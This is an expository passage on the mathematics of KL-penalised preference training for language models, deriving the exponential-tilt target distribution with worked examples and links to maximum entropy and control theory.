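# Exponential-family target distributions in preference-based alignment of language models

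## What is being optimised when a language model is trained on preferences?

Preference-based alignment adjusts a language model using people's judgements about which of its responses are better. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text, and often after it has learned to imitate example answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns from these comparisons to assign a numerical reward, and the language model is then trained to increase that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the version it started from. When the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the distribution of responses that best balances reward against penalty has an exact formula and belongs to an exponential family.

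### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete responses, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls a policy. Preference training changes this distribution. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, write continuations 24 tokens long. There are nearly 10<sup>113</sup> possible continuations of that length, too many to list, so researchers estimate most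 sums over responses by drawing samples.

The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training. Developers keep a frozen copy because the penalty measures how much the trained model differs from it.

### From comparisons to a reward

People are poor at rating responses on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues at one point asked their labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and the scores drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing model. Comparisons are easier, so the usual data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

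*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the preference data used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are quite noisy.

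A reward model is a network, often a language model with its output layer replaced, that returns a single number r(x, y). To fit it to comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

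Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). This is logistic regression on reward differences, as Zhao (2026) describes it in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

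The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A reward of 4 therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether a response is good. The InstructGPT developers shifted their rewards so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Doubling every reward does change the predictions, turning a predicted preference of 0.73 into one of 0.88, so Raheja and Pochhi (2026) go too far when they conclude in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the reward is "scale-free". The scale matters later, when training has to balance reward against something else.

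### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin that always lands heads has zero.

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

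$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though, because exchanging its arguments changes its value. Take the fair coin F = (0.5, 0.5) and the biased coin B = (0.9, 0.1):

$$\mathrm{KL}(F \| B) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.511$$

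$$\mathrm{KL}(B \| F) = 0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368$$

In the extreme case where C always lands heads, KL(C‖F) is only 0.693, while KL(F‖C) is infinite because F sometimes lands tails, which has zero probability under C.

Preference training normally uses KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference model. This penalty stays finite if the trained model stops writing something the reference model writes, but it is infinite if the trained model writes something to which the reference model gives zero probability. Language models rarely give exactly zero probability to anything, but as Zhao notes, the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, so the asymmetry matters in practice.

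KL(π‖π_ref) is also the average of the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their models at about 10 nats from its reference, which is a large shift for continuations of 24 tokens. Since e<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, continuations drawn from that model were, by geometric mean, about 22,000 times as probable under it as under the reference.

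### Exponential families

Most people who have met machine learning have met one exponential family already, the softmax. It turns a list of scores s₁, …, s_k into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A language model uses a softmax at every step to turn its scores for the next token into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" T below 1 before the softmax sharpens the distribution. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sampled at T = 0.7, which multiplies every score by about 1.43.

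The softmax treats all options alike before it looks at their scores. The general definition, which Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, sets out in full, lets them start from any base distribution a(y):

$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{a(y)\, e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_y a(y)\, e^{\lambda s(y)}$$

Here s(y) is the score, and λ is the natural parameter, which sets how strongly the score counts. Z_λ is the partition function, the total weight we divide by so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential family is the set of distributions we get by varying λ while keeping a and s fixed. At λ = 0 we get the base distribution. The score can also be a vector, in which case λ has one entry for each component.

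For example, suppose options A, B and C have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and scores 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-scoring option is initially the least likely.

| λ | Z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2,248 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At λ = 1, B is the most probable option because C's higher score does not yet outweigh its low starting probability. By λ = 5, the base distribution hardly matters.

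### The objective

With these parts in hand, the standard objective fits on one line. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where the outer average runs over prompts. The KL coefficient β is a price: each nat of departure from the reference model costs β units of reward. On one of their summarisation tasks Ziegler and colleagues set β = 0.1, having rescaled the reward so that its standard deviation under the original model was 1. At that price a further 10 nats of departure pays for itself only if it raises the average reward by more than one standard deviation. A value of β means little without such information about the reward's scale, which is one reason why values from different papers are hard to compare.

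Equivalently, the objective is to maximise the average of a modified reward, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and most software implements it this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. Unlike an ordinary reward, the modified reward depends on the policy, so it changes as the policy changes.

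The penalty is older than RLHF for language. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory, and used it to fine-tune recurrent networks that generated melodies and text encodings of molecules. They wrote their rewards by hand, partly from rules of music theory, and did not fully trust them. They also wanted the networks to keep their output varied and retain what they had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty in 2019 for GPT-2, with a reward learned from human choices. InstructGPT applied it to general instruction-following in 2022, using a model already fine-tuned on example answers as the reference. The 2026 textbook still describes the penalty as typical of RLHF. Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the term and only reweights it, so that it is strongest where the pre-trained model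 was most certain.

The InstructGPT developers trained some models on the two-term objective above, but the models they named InstructGPT had a third term in their objective, which summaries often omit. It rewarded the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text. The developers added it because preference training had lowered performance on public language benchmarks. Results about the two-term objective therefore do not apply exactly to the InstructGPT models.

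### Why reward alone is a poor objective

Without the penalty, training would maximise the expected reward alone. For a given prompt, this is the average of the responses' rewards, weighted by the model's probabilities. The average reaches its maximum only when all the weight is on responses with the highest reward. The maximiser therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or divides it in any way among those that tie for the top score. The size of the margin makes no difference. If the top response's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, people would prefer it only 50.25% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, but the maximiser still gives the other response zero probability.

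Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a faulty reward. Collapse would occur even if the optimiser could try every response and r captured human preferences perfectly, because the model that maximises r gives a single response to each prompt.

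Collapsing to a single output may be acceptable when someone wants a summary of a document, since they want a good summary and the collapsed model always returns the best one. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this view, but reply that a model that keeps a full distribution can express uncertainty, and that a language model's most likely output is often poor. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the most *probable* output, while the collapsed model returns the output with the highest *reward*, which is the best one if the reward is right. The point about uncertainty holds even if the reward is right, and so does the simpler point that people want varied answers to many requests, such as for a story or a list of ideas.

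Ziegler and colleagues ran the experiment without a penalty. They trained a small GPT-2 to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The trained model gave the same continuation for all three passages that they print, a string of words ending "flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive, though no reader would call it happy. Because the result combines collapse with a faulty reward, it is not clean evidence for the argument of Korbak and colleagues, which does not depend on evidence of this kind. It does show that a model trained without a penalty can score very highly on a reward while failing to do what the reward was meant to encourage.

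The same experiment bears on which part of the penalty does the work. KL divergence splits into two pieces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$$

Subtracting the KL penalty therefore favours high entropy and responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the gibberish only became more varied. The log π_ref term also fails on its own. Jaques and colleagues worked out the version that adds this term to the reward and leaves out entropy, and its optimal policy is again deterministic because it still maximises an average of fixed scores.

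### Objective, target and trained model

The objective, the distribution that maximises it and the trained model are three different things, though discussions of RLHF often conflate them. The objective J assigns a number to each policy. The target π* is the policy that maximises J over all possible policies. It is an exponential tilt of the reference model, obtained by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalising. In the notation of exponential families, the reference model is the base distribution, the reward is the score and λ = 1/β. The trained model is the policy that a particular network reaches after a finite number of updates. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them and adjusts the network in small steps, without ever computing π*.

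Korbak and colleagues argue for separating the choice of a target from its approximation, because the two can fail separately. Ziegler and colleagues report an example of each failure. In the first, the optimiser worked well on the wrong objective, because a coding error had reversed the sign of the reward without removing the pull towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned overnight to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The second example is their sentiment experiment, where the objective was the intended one. They knew the reward function exactly, so they could estimate the target's expected reward at moderate KL values by sampling. After two million training continuations, their models' reward was still well below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

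## Why does a KL penalty lead to an exponential tilt?

We can find the policy that maximises the objective with a few lines of algebra. The objective is an average over prompts, and the policy can be any distribution for each prompt, so we can solve for one prompt at a time and leave the prompt x out of the notation.

For one prompt, the objective is the average of the modified reward:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

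The reward can go inside the logarithm, because r(y) = β log e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>. This gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominators summed to one. They sum to the partition function Z instead, so we divide them by Z and call the result π*:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

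Each denominator equals Zπ*(y). Taking the constant log Z out of the sum leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy now appears only in the last term. Since that divergence is zero at π = π* and positive everywhere else, J has exactly one maximiser, π*, and its maximum is β log Z. Any other policy falls short of that maximum by β KL(π‖π*), which is its regret. With the prompt restored, the target is

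$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

with a separate Z for every prompt.

Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula in 2019 without a derivation or a reference. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point this out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and supply a proof, which is essentially the argument above. Dymetman traces the result to control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) obtained it independently, and thinks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

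The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. Suppose a policy moves a little probability from one response to another. To first order, this improves the objective if the second response has the higher modified reward, which is the reward minus β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. At the optimum no such move can improve the objective, so every response must have the same modified reward, β log Z. A response with a higher reward therefore needs a higher log-ratio to cancel the advantage. Since the log-ratio rises linearly with the reward, the ratio itself rises exponentially.

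### What training has to do with the target

The identity holds for every policy, so among the policies that a given network can represent, the one with the highest J also has the lowest KL(π‖π*), even if none of them equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to the target. This divergence measures how far the policy is from the target, while the penalty measures how far it has moved from the reference model.

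*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes J as proportional to −KL(π‖π*). This is slightly loose, because J also includes the constant β log Z. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it matters when monitoring training. Developers can estimate J by sampling responses, scoring them and computing log-ratios, but they can't convert that estimate into a distance from the target unless they know Z.

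Estimating Z is expensive, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Training gets by without it. Z does not depend on the policy, so it drops out of the gradient, and it also cancels when we compare two policies:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The usual policy-gradient formula is derived for a fixed reward, but the modified reward changes with the policy, which adds a term to the gradient. Korbak and colleagues show that this term is −β times the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses. This average is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one, so the extra term is zero. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can therefore optimise J without modification.

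### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.5, 0.3e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2e² ≈ 1.478. They sum to Z ≈ 2.793, so log Z ≈ 1.027. Dividing the weights by Z gives the target in the last row below.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference | J | Regret |
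|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| B or C, evenly | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.241 |
| Target | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

In each row, J is the mean reward minus the KL divergence, and the regret is 1.027 − J. Computing KL(π‖π*) directly gives the same regrets. For example, the policy that always answers C has KL(π‖π*) = −log 0.529 ≈ 0.637.

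When the penalty is one unit of reward per nat of KL divergence, the policy with the highest reward scores worse than the untrained model. Always answering C raises the mean reward by 1.3, but its divergence from the reference model is 1.609 nats, so the penalty exceeds the gain. The target raises the mean reward by half as much but stays much closer to the reference model.

B's reward is above the reference model's average of 0.7, yet B loses a little probability. The reason is that a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, here 1.027. We can see this by writing the tilt as

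$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(y) - \beta\log Z}{\beta}\right)$$

The threshold β log Z is a soft maximum of the rewards. It is close to the reference model's mean reward when β is very large and rises towards the highest reward as β shrinks.

Halving β to 0.5 raises the threshold to 1.306, and the target probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. B now loses nearly half of its original probability. The mean reward rises to 1.764 and the KL divergence to 0.915. Always answering C now scores higher than the reference model, 1.195 against 0.700. The two policies score the same at β ≈ 0.81.

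### Odds, constants and scale

The ratio of two responses' probabilities under the target does not involve Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, the reference odds of C to A are 0.4. The reward difference of 2 multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.39 at β = 1, giving 2.96. Adding a fourth response would lower both probabilities but leave their ratio unchanged.

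Small reward differences therefore have small effects, unlike under pure reward maximisation. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.11, but a lead of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. How soft the tilt is depends on the size of the reward differences relative to β.

The target depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. The weights and Z are all multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this result allowing a different constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry comparisons leave these same constants undetermined, but that does not affect the target. The constants do change the optimal value, β log Z, so a higher optimal value on one prompt than on another does not by itself mean that the model serves the first prompt better.

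Rescaling the rewards does change the target. Rewards enter it only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 give the target 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 again. If a retrained reward model produces a larger spread of scores, this strengthens the tilt even when β stays the same.

### Responses the reference model does not give

The tilt multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target, however high its reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) therefore describes the limit of an infinitely strong tilt as reward maximisation among the responses the reference model can produce.

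With finite rewards and β above zero, the target gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, even the one with the lowest reward. Lowering a response's reward therefore makes it rarer but cannot rule it out entirely.

Language models rarely assign a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the support property means that rare responses need a much higher reward to become likely. For a response with reference probability 10<sup>−12</sup> to become as likely as one with 10<sup>−2</sup>, its reward must be higher by β log 10<sup>10</sup>, or about 23β. That is 23 units of reward at β = 1, but only 2.3 at the β = 0.1 used in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation task. The reference model therefore protects against strange responses much less than the phrase "zero stays zero" suggests.

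### The derivatives of log Z

To see how the target changes with λ = 1/β, write Z<sub>λ</sub> for the partition function and π<sub>λ</sub> for the target at λ. Differentiating log Z<sub>λ</sub> brings down a factor of r in each term of the sum:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log Z_\lambda = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,r(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$$

The first derivative is the mean reward under the target. Differentiating again gives the variance:

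$$\frac{d^2}{d\lambda^2}\log Z_\lambda = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)$$

The reward variance is positive unless every possible response has the same reward, so with that one exception, a stronger tilt raises the target's mean reward. In the three-response example, the variance is 0.586 at λ = 1, so raising λ to 1.1 should add about 0.059 to the mean reward. The exact increase is 0.057. By λ = 2 the variance has fallen to 0.254, because most of the probability is already on C and the mean reward can't rise much further.

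The same derivatives show that β is the marginal gain in mean reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference model. The target's divergence is λE[r] − log Z<sub>λ</sub>, where the mean is under π<sub>λ</sub>. As λ increases, the mean reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, and the divergence grows at λ times that rate. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1/λ = β. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.414 and the KL divergence by 0.593. This is a gain of 0.70 per nat, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

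The target π* has the highest reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy with more reward at that divergence would have a higher J than π*, which the identity rules out. Varying β therefore traces the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and setting a limit on the divergence is another way to choose a point on it.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, use the second derivative to find the cost of optimising the wrong reward. Let h be the reward that people intended and r the one used in training, and suppose that training reaches the target for r exactly. The regret, measured with h, is β KL(π_r‖π_h), where π_r and π_h are the two targets. Moving gradually from r to h through the mixtures r_t = (1 − t)r + th, they obtain, in the notation used here,

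$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_h) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{r_t}}(h-r)\,dt$$

An error that is the same for every response has no variance and causes no loss, which is consistent with the invariance to constants. Otherwise, the loss depends on how much the error varies among responses that are likely under these intermediate targets, which may be rare under the reference model.

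### When the target exists

The derivation divides by Z, so Z has to be finite. Dymetman gives two sufficient conditions. The first is that the set of responses is finite, as it is for a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. The second is that the rewards have an upper bound M, which makes Z at most e<sup>M/β</sup>. Real systems have a length limit, so their target distributions exist. In a mathematical model where rewards have no upper bound, Z can be infinite if high rewards are not rare enough. J then has no upper bound either, and no policy maximises it.

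A policy can also have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, for instance if it gives probability to a response that the reference model never produces. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) checks that the identity still holds in this case when rewards are bounded. Both sides equal minus infinity, so such a policy cannot outperform π*.

### Yes-or-no rewards

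For most rewards, Z has no simple expression, but it does when the reward takes only two values. In training on mathematics or programming, developers often replace the learned reward with a verifier, a program that returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives closed formulas for this case.

Let p be the probability that the reference model answers the prompt correctly. The tilt multiplies the weight of every correct response by e<sup>λ</sup> and leaves the incorrect ones alone, so

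$$Z_\lambda = 1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda}, \qquad \mu(\lambda) = \frac{p\,e^{\lambda}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}}$$

where μ(λ) is the target's success rate. Correct responses keep their relative probabilities, and so do incorrect ones. All that changes is the split between the two groups, and the odds of success simply grow by a factor of e<sup>λ</sup>. Taking logarithms gives the strength needed for a chosen success rate:

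$$\lambda(\mu) = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The KL divergence from the reference model is also that of a two-way split:

$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

It approaches −log p as μ approaches 1. Even near-perfect accuracy therefore has a finite cost, about 2.3 nats when p is 10%.

Suppose we want a success rate of 90%. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, the odds must increase from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. That requires λ = log 81 ≈ 4.4, or β of about 0.23. If the reference model succeeds half the time, the factor is only 9 and β is about 0.45. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. The table adds two harder cases, and its second column shows the effect of keeping β at 0.23, the value for the 10% case.

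| Reference success rate | Target success rate at β ≈ 0.228 | β needed for 90% | KL cost of 90% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5% | 0.110 | 5.89 |
| 1% | 45% | 0.147 | 3.82 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.228 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.455 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 99.9% | infinite | 0 |

Dymetman concludes that comparing different base models at a fixed β confuses how much success the developer is asking for with how good each model already was. He suggests choosing μ and deriving β from it. The table can equally describe five prompts in one training run, since p varies with question difficulty. With a single β, the target is near-certain success on the easy prompts and occasional success on the hardest ones.

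Setting μ directly requires an estimate of p, which a developer can get by running the verifier on a batch of the reference model's answers. This is easy when p is 10%. When p is 0.1%, a batch of 100 answers contains no correct one about nine times in ten, so the estimate is zero and the formula for λ has no finite value. Pooling prompts makes the estimate steadier but does not solve the problem. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the closed form of β log Z in a training method, with the policy that generated the training samples as the reference model. It warns that the success rate must be specific to both the prompt and that policy, because a global average generally estimates a different quantity.

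The same work allows the two rewards to be any numbers r₋ and r₊, since some developers give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. Only the gap between them affects the target. Changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap, which has the same effect as halving β. If p is 10% and β is about 0.455, this change raises the target's success rate from 50% to 90%.

Changing what counts as success can make the strength of the tilt vary by prompt without anyone setting it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies an objective based on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. The optimum is still an exponential tilt of the reference model, but with an effective coefficient

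$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

where p* is the optimal policy's own success rate on a single attempt. With k = 4, a prompt on which p* is 5% has an effective coefficient of about 0.29β, and one on which it is 50% has 2β. The tilt is thus stronger on hard prompts and weaker on easy ones, because a further correct attempt adds little once one of the four is likely to succeed anyway. The formula does not give the target outright, since p* depends on β_eff and β_eff on p*, so the two have to be solved for together.

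## How is the tilt related to maximum entropy and to Bayes' rule?

Preference training sets the weight of the KL penalty, and the average reward follows from that weight. In an older approach from physics and statistics, one fixes an average first and then chooses among the many distributions with that average, and the result is again an exponential tilt.

### Maximum entropy with a base distribution

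The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle in 1957. We should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that match the averages we know, because any other would assume information we don't have.

Suppose we know only that a die's rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The one with the highest entropy gives the faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.348, each about 1.45 times the one before. This is an exponential tilt of a fair die, with the number on the face as the score and λ ≈ 0.37. Jaynes used the maximum-entropy principle to rederive statistical mechanics, where the known average is the energy and the result is the Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with energy. In preference training, the reward corresponds to negative energy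 and β corresponds to temperature.

Entropy treats all outcomes alike, which suits a die but not text. Solomon Kullback worked with a version of the problem that starts from a base distribution and looks for the distribution in a given set with the lowest KL divergence from it. If the base is the uniform distribution u over N outcomes, then KL(q‖u) = log N − H(q), so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing entropy, as in Jaynes's version. Imre Csiszár studied the geometry of this problem in 1975. The solution is called the I-projection of the base onto the set.

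### Why the tilt is the closest distribution with its mean reward

Let π<sub>λ</sub> be the tilt of the reference model at strength λ, let m be its mean reward, and let q be any other distribution with the same mean. By the definition of the tilt,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \lambda r(y) - \log Z_\lambda$$

Averaged over q, the right-hand side is λm − log Z<sub>λ</sub>. This depends on q only through its mean reward, so we get the same number if we average over π<sub>λ</sub>, and that average is KL(π<sub>λ</sub>‖π_ref). Averaged over q, the left-hand side is KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π<sub>λ</sub>). Therefore

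$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_\lambda) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term on the right is positive unless q = π<sub>λ</sub>, so every other distribution with mean reward m is further from the reference model. Mathematicians call the equation the Pythagorean identity because it has the form of Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. Dymetman stresses that the proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and uses no calculus or Lagrange multipliers. He also shows that with finitely many responses, for each mean strictly between the lowest and highest reward, some λ gives that mean. This λ is unique because the mean reward rises with λ.

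We can check this on the earlier example, where the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The target at β = 1 had a mean reward of 1.350. Now forget β and look at distributions with that mean:

| A | B | C | KL from reference | KL from the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.358 |
| 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.059 |
| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.323 | 0 |
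| 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.009 |

The two divergences differ by 0.323 in every row, as the identity implies, and the third row is the closest to the reference model. We can recover λ from the odds of B against A, which are 0.6 under the reference model and 1.631 in the third row. The odds increase by a factor of 2.718 for one unit of reward, so λ = log 2.718 = 1.

### Penalties, budgets and required rewards

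A developer can pose the trade-off between reward and divergence in three ways:

- maximise the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence;
- maximise the mean reward with a KL divergence of at most κ;
- minimise the KL divergence with a mean reward of at least m.

The tilt π* solves all three problems. It maximizes J, so no policy can match it on either mean reward or divergence and do better on the other. In the example, a coefficient of β = 1, a divergence budget of 0.323 nats and a required mean reward of 1.350 all give the same distribution.

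In the budget version, the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint is β, the marginal gain in mean reward per nat. In the version with a required reward, the multiplier is λ, since each further unit of mean reward requires λ more nats. This correspondence fails at the extremes. Always answering C uses 1.609 nats, so a larger budget does not constrain the model, and β is zero. A required mean of 2 forces the model to answer C every time, which takes an infinite λ.

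The three versions respond differently when the rewards are rescaled. Doubling every reward strengthens the tilt if β is fixed, but if the KL budget is fixed, the solution doesn't change and its β doubles.

They also differ when there are many prompts. A limit on the average divergence over prompts is a single constraint with a single multiplier, so every prompt has the same β. A separate limit for each prompt gives each its own β. Suppose that rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that the reference model succeeds half the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. With β ≈ 0.228 for every prompt, the target's success rates are 98.8% and 90%, and the divergences are 0.63 and 1.76 nats, an average of 1.19. If each prompt is instead limited to 1.19 nats, the easier prompts reach 100% at 0.69 nats, below the limit, while the harder ones reach 75%, with β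 ≈ 0.30. Average success falls from 94% to 88%, and the average divergence is also lower.

### The same form in control theory

With a uniform reference over N responses, the KL penalty turns into an entropy bonus and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \beta H(\pi) - \beta\log N$$

Apart from the constant, this is the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, for which Brian Ziebart derived the exponential solution in 2010. A uniform reference works poorly for text because nearly every string of tokens is gibberish. This is why Ziegler and colleagues got varied gibberish when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

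Kappen's and Todorov's earlier results in control theory do have an informative reference, which is the way a system moves when nobody steers it. The controller pays in KL divergence for steering it elsewhere. Todorov called such problems linearly solvable, and we can see why by following the tilt one token at a time. Let V be the average of e<sup>r/β</sup> over the reference model's completions of an unfinished response. Then the target chooses its next token with probability

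$$\pi^*(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}$$

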